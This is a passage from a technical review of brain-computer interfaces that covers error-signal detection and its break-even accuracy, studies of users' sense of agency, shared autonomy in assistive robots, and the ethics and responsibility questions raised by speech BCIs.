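Suppose a speller picks the right letter with probability p, and every wrong letter that stays in the text needs one further selection to delete it. A right letter is then worth +1 and a wrong one −1, so the average net progress per selection is

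p − (1 − p)

With a detector, only the right letters that escape a false alarm count as progress, and only the mistakes that escape detection need deleting. Cancelled letters count as zero. Net progress becomes

p(1 − f) − (1 − p)(1 − s)

The second expression is larger than the first only if

(1 − p)s > pf

The detector must cancel more wrong letters than right ones. It does so only when the speller's accuracy is below s/(s + f), where s is the share of wrong letters it catches and f is the share of right letters it flags by mistake. A detector that catches 80% of wrong letters and flags 10% of right ones breaks even at 89% accuracy.

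| Speller accuracy | Net progress without detector | Net progress with detector | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.30 | 0.515 | 19% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.68 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.79 | 53% |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.845 | 70% |

The same detector helps a weak speller a lot but hinders a good one. A speller with well-calibrated confidence can therefore apply the rule to each letter separately. With this detector, it would act on an alarm if the letter's posterior probability was 70% and ignore it if the probability was 95%.

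The calculation leaves out the time spent watching for an ErrP. At 80% accuracy, net progress rises by 13%, so watching must add less than 13% to the time each selection takes for the correction to save time. One extra second is acceptable if a selection takes ten seconds but not if it takes two. Many spellers already show each result for a moment, and for them watching adds no time.

It also assumes that a wrong letter does as much harm as a right letter does good. If an uncancelled mistake were ten times as bad, the break-even accuracy would rise from 89% to 98.8%, so even a very accurate device would benefit from the detector. But this holds only if cancelling prevents the harm.

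### Live tests with spellers

Schmidt and colleagues tested their speller on 11 healthy people, after excluding one who could not control it. The detector trained on live spelling was right 89.1% of the time and raised false alarms on about 5% of correct results. If a fifth of the results were wrong, as in the training data, it must have caught about two thirds of the mistakes. The rule then gives a break-even accuracy of 93%, close to the 95% at which the researchers found the benefit disappeared.

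They report that spelling became 49% faster. This figure averages each person's percentage change, and the slowest spellers pushed it up. The group's average speed rose by a third, from 1.66 to 2.22 characters a minute. The four people with the lowest accuracy at least roughly doubled their speed, two people's speed did not change, and two became slower.

The comparison also favours the detector because the researchers made the speller error-prone. They reduced the number of times each group or character appeared until accuracy was just above 70%. Someone spelling without a detector might do better with more repetitions and fewer mistakes. A fair comparison would test each version with the number of repetitions that works best for it.

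In *Online use of error-related potentials in healthy users*, Spüler, Bensch and colleagues (2012) tested ErrP correction with people who might need it. Chavarriaga and colleagues report that five participants had ALS and one had Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Correction gave these six an average of 0.37 extra bits of information per selection, compared with 0.73 for eight able-bodied people of similar age and 0.44 for nine younger ones. The gain for the six was modest, since a perfect choice among 36 characters carries 5.2 bits. The participants with ALS still had ErrPs similar in shape to those of healthy people.

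Other conditions may weaken the signal more. *Differences in Characteristics of Error-Related Potentials Between Individuals With Spinal Cord Injury* compared injured and able-bodied people but did not test live correction. It found noisier ErrPs in the injured group and concluded that correction would probably work less well for them.

Spüler and colleagues, like Schmidt and colleagues, found that people with less accurate spelling gained more from correction. Perrin and colleagues found the opposite in 16 healthy people. Both patterns are possible under the break-even rule, because the better spellers in Perrin and colleagues' study also had slightly fewer false alarms. Some participants whose ErrPs were easy to detect still preferred to spell without correction, because they noticed no benefit. Users see a correct letter disappear with every false alarm, and they may remember that more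 than a wrong letter they didn't have to delete.

### Imagined movements

A brain-computer interface (BCI) that decodes imagined movements makes many mistakes, so there is more to correct. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe a live test by Ferrez and Millán in which two people used such a BCI to move a cursor left or right, one step at a time. The system returned the cursor to its previous position when it detected an error-related potential (ErrP). The share of wrong moves fell from about 30% to less than 9%, and the rate of information transfer tripled.

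The person moving the cursor would notice a smaller improvement than the tripling of the information rate. If the detector was 80% accurate for both right and wrong moves, it cancelled 38% of all moves, including a fifth of the right ones. Net progress towards the target rose from 0.40 to 0.50 steps per command, a gain of 25%. The information rate rose more because it increases steeply as moves become more reliable, and because it is calculated as if the user had an ideal code to exploit that reliability, which is not the case when moving a cursor.

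Bevilacqua, Perdikis and Millán (2020), in *On Error-Related Potentials During Sensorimotor-Based Brain-Computer Interface*, asked whether people still produce ErrPs while busy imagining movements. Ten people, one of them an intended end user of such systems, tried to spell words by imagining movements that pushed a cursor left or right. Without their knowledge, the computer played back earlier control signals that were wrong about 20% of the time. The researchers also tested whether a bar showing the decoder's progress would reveal mistakes in advance and weaken the ErrP. Detection accuracy was 74% with the bar and 78% without it, a difference that was not significant.

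ErrPs were therefore present, but they were hardly strong enough to be useful. If those accuracies cover all trials, they are below the 80% that a detector would score by never raising an alarm. The AUC was 0.71 with the bar. If the detector's scores for right and wrong moves follow two bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off at 80% control accuracy would catch only about 8% of mistakes and raise net progress from 0.600 to about 0.605. The participant with the clearest ErrPs had an AUC of 0.89 without the bar, which would raise net progress to about 0.67. Bevilacqua and colleagues ran the detector after the experiment and say that such a speller would still need a backspace.

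### A robot that switches targets

If a robot has only two options, knowing that one is wrong identifies the other. In *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*, Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues applied this idea to an industrial robot called Baxter. A light showed the person which of two objects was the right one. The robot first moved its arm sideways towards one of them, and the software examined the next 0.8 seconds of EEG. If it found an error-related potential (ErrP), the robot switched to the other object before reaching forward. The software needed only 50 trials of training, and 11 of the 12 people recruited had never used an EEG system.

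The results with live correction come from four people. Even when the researchers reanalysed the data with all the trials available for training, the detector was right only 64% of the time, and it did worse live. The researchers had programmed the robot's first choice to be correct in 70% of trials. Because there were only two options, the final choice was right exactly when the detector was right, so ignoring the EEG would have given better results. Part of the reason is that the researchers set the cut-off to favour catching mistakes over avoiding false alarms, since a missed mistake could injure someone. The experiment shows that a robot can respond to an ErrP in time, but it doesn't show that doing so made the robot more accurate.

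The brain signals that followed the detector's own mistakes were more promising. When a mistake made the robot act against the person's intent, for example by switching away from the right object, the person's brain produced a second ErrP about twice as large as the first. In offline analysis, the software detected these second ErrPs with 74% accuracy overall and 87% in trials where the robot had started towards the right object. A robot could use them to reverse a bad correction, although Salazar-Gomez and colleagues did not try this live.

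### Error signals in motor cortex

People with implanted electrodes may not need an EEG cap to correct errors. In *Augmenting intracortical brain-machine interface with neurally driven error detectors*, Even-Chen, Stavisky and colleagues (2017) recorded from motor and premotor cortex in two monkeys that selected targets on a keyboard-like grid with a BCI cursor. By about 400 milliseconds after a selection, a classifier could use this activity to distinguish right selections from wrong ones with 97% accuracy in one monkey and 94% in the other. At the moment of selection, it was already 83% to 85% accurate.

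The monkeys received a drink for correct selections, so the signal might have reflected the expected reward rather than a mistake. The researchers checked this in one monkey by rewarding every trial, and in a separate test they removed the sounds that marked success. Neither change affected detection. Differences in cursor and hand movement also couldn't explain most of the signal, although the controls could not fully rule out differences in intended movement.

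Even-Chen and colleagues then used the signal in real time in two ways. One version waited 400 milliseconds after each selection and undid it if the detector found an error, which raised the rate of communication by 20% in one monkey and 32% in the other. The other version checked just before the selection and, if it predicted a mistake, required the cursor to stay on the target for another 50 milliseconds, giving the monkey a chance to move it away. This raised the rate by 24% and 23%.

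In the version that delays a selection, a false alarm wastes a twentieth of a second instead of a whole selection, so the detector can be useful even when mistakes are rare. The break-even rule for spellers doesn't account for this. Undoing is less certain to help. In the experiment, both the ordinary system and the one with a detector paused after every selection. When the researchers recalculated the results without that pause, undoing no longer helped in every case.

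These gains also came from a deliberately weaker decoder and a task made hard enough that about a fifth of selections were wrong. When the researchers tested a better decoder in one monkey, delaying doubtful selections improved communication by 8% on a grid of 36 targets and 18% on a grid of 49.

Even-Chen, Stavisky and colleagues (2018), in *Feasibility of Automatic Error Detect-and-Undo System in Human Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces*, looked for the same signal in two people with implants. According to EMBS, a biomedical engineering society, they found that errors changed motor cortex activity in people too.

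### Movement without a clear moment of error

In a speller, the result appears at a known time, so the detector can examine the EEG from that moment. When a robot arm drifts slowly towards the wrong cup, one person may notice after half a second and another after two, so the software has no fixed point from which to examine the signal. Chavarriaga and colleagues add that ErrP experiments typically leave two seconds or more between events, which is far too long for a cursor that the decoder updates many times a second.

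Recordings from inside the skull make it easier to search continuously for error signals. In *Detection of Error Related Neuronal Responses Recorded by Electrocorticography in Humans*, Milekovic, Ball and colleagues (2013) used electrodes on the surface of the brain to look for errors during continuous movement. Detection was fairly accurate within a margin of several hundred milliseconds. In *Error detection and correction in intracortical brain–machine interfaces controlling two finger groups*, Wallace, Benyamini and colleagues (2023) stopped a BCI-controlled finger whenever their detector found an error. This significantly improved stopping in one of their monkeys.

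*Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* (Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues, 2026) extended continuous correction to people with spinal cord injuries. The researchers defined an error as any period when the cursor moved away from its target, and trained a classifier to recognise these periods from motor cortex activity in four people with implants. In live use, the system cut the cursor's speed to 30% of the decoded value whenever it detected an error. The cursor kept moving, so the user could still see the effect of their commands and correct them.

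Damping has the same break-even point as cancelling. If the cursor moves the right way a share p of the time at constant speed, damping to 30% changes net progress by

0.7 × [(1 − p)s − pf]

Slowing the cursor has 70% of the benefit of a full stop when the movement is wrong, and 70% of the loss when it is right. The advantage of slowing is that repeated false alarms can't freeze the cursor.

Damping significantly improved cursor control, though in different ways for different people. It also helped in a click-and-drag game and in tasks from the Cybathlon, a competition for users of assistive technology, without new training for each task. Without damping, three of the four people already reached more than 90% of targets, while the fourth reached 37%. For the first three, the likely benefit was smoother and more precise movement.

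Gontier and colleagues checked whether the detector had only learned the direction in which the cursor tended to drift on a given day. They found that it detected errors in every direction and was no more accurate on days with stronger drift. However, their offline tests left out most sessions with good control because those sessions contained too few errors. The detector's accuracy is therefore less certain when control is good, which is when false alarms matter most.

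Activity in motor cortex changed at least 80 milliseconds before the cursor began moving away from the target, so the change can't be a response to seeing that movement. Either the user could already see that the cursor was going off course, or the brain activity had changed in a way the decoder would misread. Activity before and during errors was similar, which fits the first explanation better. If the second is also partly true, the detector is measuring how reliable the decoder is as well as whether the user objects.

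### When the response comes too late

Most ErrPs occur after the mistake. The system that controlled the Baxter robot needed 0.8 seconds of EEG, during which an arm moving at 20 centimetres a second travels 16 centimetres. That is harmless if the arm is crossing an empty table, but if it is tipping a cup of hot tea, the tea has already spilled by then. Users also can't take back a word that a synthetic voice has already spoken.

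The device can instead show its plan and check for an ErrP before it acts. In *Error-related potentials-based human-robot intelligent system*, Wang (2022) mounted a screen on a mobile robot and had it display its intentions several times on the way to one of two targets. Each display also gave the software a definite starting point for examining the EEG, which continuous movement doesn't provide. The system detected with 77.57% accuracy whether people considered the intention right or wrong.

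In the hot tea example, the cup has a posterior of 80%, a wrong grasp costs 40 and doing nothing costs 3. If the arm highlights the cup and closes on it unless it detects an ErrP, with s = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the expected cost is

0.8 × 0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 40 = 2.32

plus the cost of the short wait. A yes/no question read with 90% accuracy costs 2.58, so the two are about equal if the wait costs a quarter as much as a question. If a wrong grasp costs 100, however, the ErrP check costs 4.72 and the arm should do nothing, which still costs 3. Like any preview that goes ahead by default, an ErrP check also depends on the user being awake and watching.

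### Surprise and inattention

An ErrP might reflect surprise rather than disapproval. Mistakes are rare in most experiments, and rare events produce brain responses of their own, including the P300. Researchers have tested this by making mistakes more frequent. According to Chavarriaga and colleagues, people still produced similar but smaller ErrPs at error rates of 40% and 50%. Rarity therefore explains only part of the response.

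False alarms caused by surprise matter more outside the laboratory, where a phone may ring just as a letter appears. Helpful actions can also surprise the user. If an arm moves sideways to find out which object the user wants, or a language model suggests a phrase the user likes but hadn't thought of, the surprise might set off a false alarm. Tests in a quiet room with a fixed task may therefore underestimate the false-alarm rate at home. A detector's training data needs to include welcome surprises as well as mistakes.

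Users also produce weaker ErrPs when they are less engaged. Responses are smaller when people watch a device than when they control it, and attention affects both the ErrP and the P300. When a tired user's spelling gets worse, the detector may therefore get worse too. Suppose tiredness reduces spelling accuracy from 80% to 65% and error detection from 80% to 40%, with false alarms still at 10%. The detector then raises net progress from 0.30 to 0.375. If detection had stayed at 80%, net progress would have been 0.515. The detector still helps, but much less than one would expect from testing it on a rested user.

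### Wrong, but what did the user want?

An error-related potential (ErrP) indicates that a result was wrong but not which result would have been right. With two options this doesn't matter, because only one other option remains. With more than two, the device can only go back to the probabilities it had before and update them using the ErrP as new evidence.

In the earlier example, the five objects on a table have probabilities of 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%. Suppose the arm highlights the first, and the detector raises an alarm. With s = 0.8 and f = 0.1, an alarm is eight times as likely if the user wants one of the other objects than if the user wants the first. Bayes' rule changes the five probabilities to about 11%, 36%, 27%, 18% and 9%. Switching automatically to the second object would be wrong almost two times in three, so the arm should offer a list or wait for another signal.

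For a speller, replacing a letter with the decoder's second choice is better than cancelling it only if the replacement is more likely to be right than wrong. At 80% accuracy, one alarm in three is false, and each false alarm replaces a right letter with a wrong one. The second choice would therefore have to be right more than 75% of the time when the first was wrong. Showing the second choice as a suggestion is safer because the user can ignore it.

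Motor cortex may provide some of the missing information. Using recordings from the monkeys, Even-Chen and colleagues decoded which of four directions led from the mistakenly selected target to the correct one. Their accuracy was 68% in one animal and 76% in the other, compared with 25% by chance. They did this offline, and the signal may have reflected the start of a corrective movement rather than knowledge of the mistake. That distinction would hardly matter for controlling a cursor, since either signal would show where the user wanted to go.

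## What users want and whether they feel in control

An error signal can show that a user objects to what a device has just done, but not whether they felt in control. People sometimes feel in control of movements that a machine chose. Feeling in control is also different from causing the outcome and from being responsible for it.

Suppose a user wants a cup, the decoder picks up only noise, and the assistant reaches for the cup because it is the nearest object. The user may feel in control even though their signal had no effect. If a stray thought closes the hand instead, the user's signal did cause the movement, but they will probably feel that the hand moved by itself. Someone who steers a wheelchair through a crowded corridor, knowing that the decoder misreads one turn in five, may be held responsible for a collision they didn't intend and didn't feel they caused.

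### Measuring the sense of agency

Psychologists call the feeling of causing an action the sense of agency. Researchers can measure it directly, by asking people after each action whether or how strongly they felt in control, or indirectly, through time perception. When people choose to press a key and hear a tone shortly afterwards, they tend to judge the gap as shorter than when something else moves their finger. Researchers therefore treat shorter estimates as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. This method avoids asking about control, a question that may prompt people to give the answer they think the experimenter wants.

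Measures of whether users feel in control don't always agree. Martín Muñoz, Berberich and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial vibrotactile feedback elicits neural correlates of sense of agency*, had 25 healthy people trigger a tone or a vibration by taking a step, and compared this with tones and vibrations that came without a step. The brain's response about a tenth of a second after the stimulus differed between the two situations, but time estimates and ratings did not differ notably. Earlier results with time estimates are also mixed, and the researchers question the method's reliability. Identical time estimates for two devices are therefore weak evidence that the devices feel the same to use.

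### A cursor that goes the right way

In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (2015), Evans, Gale and colleagues tested 15 healthy people who moved a cursor left or right by imagining clasping the hand on that side. An arrow told them which way to go. The researchers had already excluded anyone who couldn't learn to steer the cursor well. They then altered how the cursor responded to the decoder: on some trials it responded up to 3.75 seconds late, on some it moved opposite to the decoded direction, and on others it moved at random. After each trial, participants answered yes or no when asked whether they had felt in control of the cursor.

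The first experiment included eight of the participants, who said yes on 84% of trials when the cursor followed the decoder without added delay. The rate fell to 58% with the longest delay, and to between 20% and 34% when the cursor moved the opposite way. In the second experiment, delays of a second or less made no significant difference. The decoder's accuracy stayed about the same in every condition, so participants' brain activity was probably similar throughout.

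Participants' answers about whether they were in control depended mainly on what they saw. The longer the cursor moved in the direction of the arrow, the more often they said yes, even when it was moving at random. They said yes about half the time when the cursor went the right way for 62% to 68% of the trial. After Evans and colleagues allowed for the time the cursor spent going the right way, decoder accuracy explained only 0.07% of the remaining variation in the answers.

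Altering the feedback doesn't always reduce the sense of agency. When a participant's imagined movement would have sent the cursor the wrong way, reversing the feedback sent it the right way, and the participant tended to feel in control.

An assistant that corrects a poor decoder should also make users feel more in control. Suppose the decoder moves a cursor the right way 55% of the time, and an assistant that is right 90% of the time controls half of the steps while the decoder controls the other half. The cursor then goes the right way 72.5% of the time. If the pattern Evans and colleagues found holds here, the user would go from usually saying they weren't in control to usually saying they were, although their signal now determines only half of the movement. An assistant with the wrong goal would keep moving the cursor the wrong way, and the user would feel less in control. How much control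 users feel is therefore a fairly good measure of whether the device did what they wanted, but it doesn't reliably show how much of the movement they produced.

The participants' judgments were reasonable. The decoder was wrong about a fifth of the time, so its output was an imperfect record of what they had imagined, and the cursor's path was the best evidence they had. But an arrow had given them a definite goal to compare with that path. An undecided user has no such goal and might accept the assistant's choice as their own, a possibility Evans and colleagues did not test.

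Other researchers have used false feedback to make people feel more in control. *Mine Works Better* (Ziadeh, Gulyas and colleagues, 2021) reviews several such experiments. In one, a robot's hand responded to 80% of attempts, and participants rated their control at 3.1 out of 7. When the researchers added false successes to bring the rate to 90%, the rating rose to 4.6. In another experiment, flattering feedback helped people with weak signals improve, but people who had been doing well got worse.

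The appearance of what users control also matters. Ziadeh and colleagues had 22 healthy students pop virtual balloons by imagining a hand movement, which closed either a lifelike hand or a pair of blocks. The decoder worked about equally well with both. With performance held constant, people who felt more strongly that the hand or blocks belonged to them also felt more in control, though they were no less frustrated.

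### A robotic hand

Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021) measured the sense of agency with both ratings and time estimates in *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*. In their first experiment, 27 healthy people pressed a key with a finger, and later made a robotic hand press it by imagining a hand movement. A tone followed each press, and participants estimated the delay. They also rated, from 0 to 10, how closely the robotic hand's movement followed their will.

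Average time estimates were about the same for the real and robotic hands, and Caspar and colleagues conclude that people don't need sensations from their own muscles to feel like the author of an action. But two differences cancel out in those averages. When the actual delay was 100 milliseconds, participants estimated 210 on average with the real hand and 290 with the robotic one. When it was 700 milliseconds, they estimated 624 and 541. The estimates for the robotic hand were closer to the middle of the scale, as one would expect if participants were guessing more. They always used the robotic hand second, and afterwards rated their mental fatigue at 6.1 out of 10, compared with 3.1 after using their own hand. Caspar and colleagues also acknowledge that the experiment had no condition in which the finger or the hand moved without the participant's intention, so it can't show what estimates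 would look like without a sense of agency.

The ratings are more informative. People whose imagined movements were easier to decode felt more in control, although nobody had told them their scores. A second experiment with 30 new participants found the same, using decoders that were only about 60% accurate. Evans and colleagues, by contrast, found that decoder accuracy hardly mattered once they accounted for what the cursor had done. What participants saw could explain both results. The robotic hand always obeyed the decoder, so better decoding also made it more likely to move when the participant wanted. In the second experiment, time estimates got shorter as ratings of control rose, but the correlation was only −0.11.

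### When the user can feel the movement

A person who uses a cursor or a robotic hand only sees the result. Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022), in *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, studied a man with tetraplegia whose own hand moved. An implant in his motor cortex decoded four hand movements, and electrical stimulation of his forearm muscles produced them. A screen hid his real hand and showed a virtual one in its place. In one experiment, the stimulation and the virtual hand each produced either the movement he intended or its opposite.

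| Movement of his real hand | Movement he saw | Trials on which he said he was in control |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Intended | 100% |
| Intended | Opposite | 68.9% |
| Opposite | Intended | 52.2% |
| Opposite | Opposite | 7.6% |

What he felt influenced him more than what he saw, even though he could not sense the position of his fingers. He may have learned to recognise each pattern of stimulation on his skin. Still, when his real hand did the opposite of what he intended but the virtual hand made the intended movement, he said he was in control on just over half of the trials. A display that shows the intended movement could therefore hide a mistake from the user.

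The movement also changed the signal the decoder was reading. Activity in his motor cortex reflected the movement he intended before the stimulation, but afterwards it reflected the movement his hand was making. If he tried to open his hand and the stimulation closed it, the decoder's score for "open" fell and its score for "close" rose. A device that keeps collecting evidence after it starts to move could therefore accumulate evidence for its own mistake, much like an assistant that treats movement from its own push as a sign of the user's intent. To avoid this, the device could give less weight to signals that arrive after the movement starts, or its designers could train the decoder on examples of wrong movements.

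Decoding was also more accurate on trials where the user felt in control. Serino and colleagues suggest that the sense of agency itself may improve the signal. But when they compared trials with the same feedback, the difference in accuracy was significant for only one of the two mixed conditions, and a clear signal might equally have caused the feeling of control. All these results come from one very experienced user, and electrical stimulation doesn't feel like a natural movement.

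### What happens before the movement

Whether a user feels in control also depends on the state of their brain before the device acts. In *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025) reexamined the same man's recordings from the 210 trials in which his real and virtual hands did not match. His motor cortex had a rhythm of about eight cycles a second, and where it was in its cycle a quarter of a second before the hand moved predicted whether he would say he was in control.

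In a separate experiment, he watched a rotating clock and reported when his hand had moved. He reported intended movements as happening about 114 milliseconds earlier, relative to their true time, than movements the stimulator produced at random. The intended movements he reported as earliest, relative to their true time, tended to begin at the same point in the cycle that was associated with feeling in control.

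Bertoni and colleagues then tested 30 healthy people, who closed a virtual hand by imagining the movement and rated their control from 1 to 9. Without their knowledge, the hand closed regardless of their EEG on two thirds of the trials. The researchers analysed only those trials, to exclude differences in how well the decoder worked. The ratings still varied with a similar rhythm over the brain's movement areas, even though the participants weren't controlling the hand. A single rating is therefore weak evidence about a device, and comparing two assistants requires many ratings of each.

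In principle, a device could make its users feel more in control, without giving them any more control, by timing its movements to the rhythm. The rhythm repeats eight times a second, so the device would never have to wait more than an eighth of a second for the favourable point. The experiments found only a correlation, so nobody has shown that this would work.

### How much help people choose

Users want more than to feel in control. In *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, Kim, Hazlett and colleagues (2010) followed ten people with spinal cord injuries as they learned over three weeks to fetch objects with a robot arm. Participants controlled the arm with a trackball and switch or with spoken commands, not a BCI. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a manual mode, in which the user steered the gripper and set its angle, or an automatic mode,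 in which the user clicked on an object in a camera image and the arm fetched it.

Automatic mode was faster and took fewer commands, but its users rated the device's effect on their lives slightly lower, averaging 2.00 on a scale from −3 to +3, compared with 2.19 for manual users. That gap is small compared with the automatic group's standard deviation of 0.67, and the researchers report no significance test for it. Each person also used only one mode, so nobody could compare them. The trial suggests that better performance need not make people more satisfied, but it doesn't show that they prefer manual control. In interviews, participants said they could benefit from the robot's autonomy, but manual users liked being in charge.

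Part of the reason may be that people find it satisfying to get better at a task, even if they remain slower than the machine. *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (2012), which appears to describe the same trial, reports that manual users became clearly faster over the three weeks, while automatic users mainly became more consistent.

People may also forgive their own mistakes more readily than a machine's. Needing more clicks was strongly correlated with lower satisfaction in the automatic group (−0.90), but only weakly in the manual group (−0.30). These figures are rough because so few people took part. It is also hard to predict how they would carry over to BCI users, who often can't tell whether they or the decoder made the mistake.

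How much automatic help benefits users depends on the person and the task. Users in manual mode took longer to fetch objects from a shelf near the floor than from one at counter height, while those in automatic mode showed no significant difference. Manual-mode users who scored higher on a test of visual perception also tended to be faster, though with so few participants that could be chance. Someone who has trouble judging angles from a camera image would therefore probably gain more than average from automatic mode.

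Because people differ so much, designers can let them choose how much help they get. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, asked 17 people, four with spinal cord injuries, to adjust how much a robot arm helped them, and all 17 arrived at a setting. The method doesn't require anyone to define the best setting. A user can give up some speed for more control without putting a number on either, which avoids much of the difficulty of asking people to say how bad each kind of mistake is.

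The best setting also changes with the risk. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, people rated how much agency they would feel with robots at four levels of autonomy, and ranked the robots for different household tasks. They said they would feel less agency when a robot acted by itself or when a third party had programmed or operated it. A robot that users had programmed themselves largely preserved their sense of agency, even though it also acted by itself. For risky tasks, such as making a snack for a child with allergies, people had a significantly stronger preference for robots that prioritized the user's control.

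Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, explored what people with mobility impairments want from robots that feed them. They note that these robots must handle differences in users' preferences and impairments, as well as possible errors in unpredictable surroundings. A person who can lean forward can take food from a fork that stops short of their mouth, but a person who can't move their neck needs the robot to bring the fork all the way in, where a mistake is more dangerous and harder to avoid.

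People may also want to change the amount of help during a meal. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (2025) describes five users with motor impairments and a community researcher who used the robot to feed themselves in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. In a second trial, a community researcher ate ten meals with the robot at home over five days. When things went wrong in ways the designers had not planned for, users coped by changing how much the robot did by itself. A BCI user could do the same only if the control for changing this setting still worked when the decoder was failing.

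### Control over speaking and over the words

Ethicists who write about speech BCIs distinguish executory control, which is control over whether and when words leave the device, from guidance control, which is control over how the device formulates them. When T15's system produced sentences while he was asleep, he had no executory control. A user who deliberately says "Ask Wren to come" and hears "Ask when to come" has executory control but lacks guidance control.

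More of one kind of control doesn't bring more of the other. An unlocking phrase gives users more control over when the device speaks but not over the wording, and it makes speech slower and less continuous. The ethics literature discusses ways of improving guidance control mostly in the abstract. T15's correction screen is a practical example, and his willingness to spend a minute on a sentence shows how much the wording can matter to him.

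Speech can also be authentic but not voluntary, or the reverse. If a decoder speaks a private thought aloud, the words may express exactly what the user thinks, but the user never chose to say them. If a user picks a suggested phrase because spelling their own would take too long, the choice is voluntary, but the phrase may not express what they think. A single accuracy score would not distinguish between these cases.

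In *A gap between reasons for skilled use of BCI speech devices*, Rainey (2023) distinguishes reasons for operating a device well from reasons for saying something, and argues that the gap between them affects whether users own their speech. For example, a skilled user of a speller that suggests phrases selects "please pour me a glass of water" because it takes only one selection. That is a good reason to select the phrase, but it doesn't explain why the user would choose those words over "water, now".

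Some of these ethicists argue that this matters more for speech than for movement. If a robot arm takes an unexpected route to the cup, the user still gets the cup, so control over the goal is what counts. But a speech device that words the same request differently may change what the user has said. This is a reason to accept more automatic help from an arm than from a speech device. There are exceptions, though. How a person touches a friend's face matters as much as the touch itself, and few people care how a device words a request to turn down the heating.

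### When words count as the user's own

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, argues that decoded content should count as a person's expression only if they can recognise it, confirm it as theirs and have others attribute it to them. Law, ethics and everyday conversation all depend on knowing what a person meant to express. A decoder may detect a word that is one of several the user is considering, a movement they are about to cancel, or an emotion they don't want to share. Such signals help a device predict what the user will do, but in Jiang's view they are not yet the user's expression.

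Jiang concludes that better electrodes will make communication faster only up to a point. They reduce errors and the number of selections a user has to make, but they also detect more thoughts that the user would have to approve or reject. People make such choices slowly. Jiang cites an estimate of about 10 bits of information a second, in tasks as different as typing and remembering. Past that point, the speed of a speech BCI would depend on how quickly its user can decide what to say and approve it.

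Requiring users to confirm every word before a device says it would set a stricter standard than the one for ordinary speech. People often speak without checking their words first, and the words still count as theirs because they could have stopped and can correct themselves afterwards. A device that speaks as the user tries to talk could meet a weaker standard if the user notices mistakes and can retract them in time.

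When a tired user approves a suggested phrase they would never have written, others can fairly hold them to the request it contains, but should be more cautious about inferring anything from its tone.

### Who answers for a decoded act

People are usually responsible for what they could control and foresee, which includes much of what they do with a BCI. A person who types an insult with a reliable BCI speller is as responsible for it as someone who types it by hand. Responsibility is harder to judge when the device is unreliable or acts on brain activity that the user cannot easily suppress.

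The wheelchair's error in the corridor was foreseeable, and its user resembles a driver who knows that the brakes are poor. But unlike the driver, who could take a bus, the user may have no other way to get around. Blaming the user for every collision would be unfair when they could avoid the risk only by staying at home. More of the responsibility then falls on whoever chose the decoder's thresholds and decided that the chair was safe to use around other people.

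Fleeting impulses are a different problem. Someone who briefly imagines shoving a rude visitor normally has time to stop before their arm moves. If a robot arm acts on the first sign of the movement, the user loses that chance, and blaming them would amount to punishing a thought. If the arm waited or asked for confirmation before acting, the user would have time to stop it.

Asking can also unfairly shift blame onto the user. In the original cup example, with 90% of answers read correctly, a log of 1,000 approved grasps would include about 27 that the user had tried to refuse. A manufacturer that treated the log as proof of consent would hold the user responsible for those grasps. The log is better evidence if it also records the device's confidence in its reading of each answer and whether the user tried to stop the movement afterwards.

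### Help as a form of freedom

All these arguments favour giving the user more control over each act. The argument for more help is that a severely paralysed person with direct control may still never manage to pick up a cup. In the robot-arm trials, the three users with paralysis completed nothing alone, but succeeded in half of their attempts with an assistant. If freedom means being able to carry out one's plans, the assistant made them freer, even though it did part of the work. A person with quadriplegia quoted in *Robot-Assisted Feeding* says that the technology gives them independence, "making me feel more free".

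Even a highly automatic device can give users more control than they have with a carer. Most people who can't feed themselves depend on a carer, who decides how to hold the fork and may also decide when they eat. A robot that chooses the angle of the fork doesn't take that choice away from them, and it may let them eat when they like.

But help adds only options that the device can recognise, and it may make others, such as the unlisted pen, harder to reach. The argument that help gives users more freedom is also weaker when the device has to guess the goal as well as carry it out. The device will complete some tasks the user didn't want, so counting completed tasks would overstate how much freedom the user had gained.

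A severely paralysed person may be able to decide how much help they want more reliably than they can steer each movement. They can make that decision once, when rested, using their most dependable way of communicating, and confirm it as many times as they like. They might let the arm choose its own grip, require it to ask before pouring anything hot, and forbid the speech system from rewording what they say. The finding that people keep their sense of agency with a robot they have programmed themselves suggests that such rules could leave users feeling in control while the device carries out most of the task. The rules would have to be easy to change, because a person who sets them in the morning may want something different by evening.

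## Training a policy for when to defer

A user who sets rules in the morning can't foresee everything that will come up during the day. The device still has to decide whether to act, ask or abstain when the rules neither always allow an act nor forbid it. Designers usually write this deference policy by hand, as a few thresholds, but a device could learn it from experience.

### What goes in and what comes out

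The policy's main input is the decoder's posterior. It can also use the context, such as whether the cup is full, and how easily the user could reverse the action. Recent corrections and signs of fatigue, such as weaker signals or slower answers, help show how reliable the posterior is. Suppose the decoder gives "grasp the cup" a probability of 80% in the morning and again in the evening. If the user corrected none of the last 20 grasps in the morning but three of the last five in the evening, the evening estimate is probably too high. A policy that uses recent corrections can learn to ask in the evening, whereas a fixed threshold would lead to the same choice both times.

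*Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Nagarajan, 2026) describes a policy of this kind but does not report an experiment. The policy's inputs are the decoder's evidence and uncertainty, the stakes, the user's state and the goals that the user or clinician has set. It chooses between fast help, guarded help (such as a ranked list or a light confirmation) and slow help (an explicit confirmation, abstaining or handing back control).

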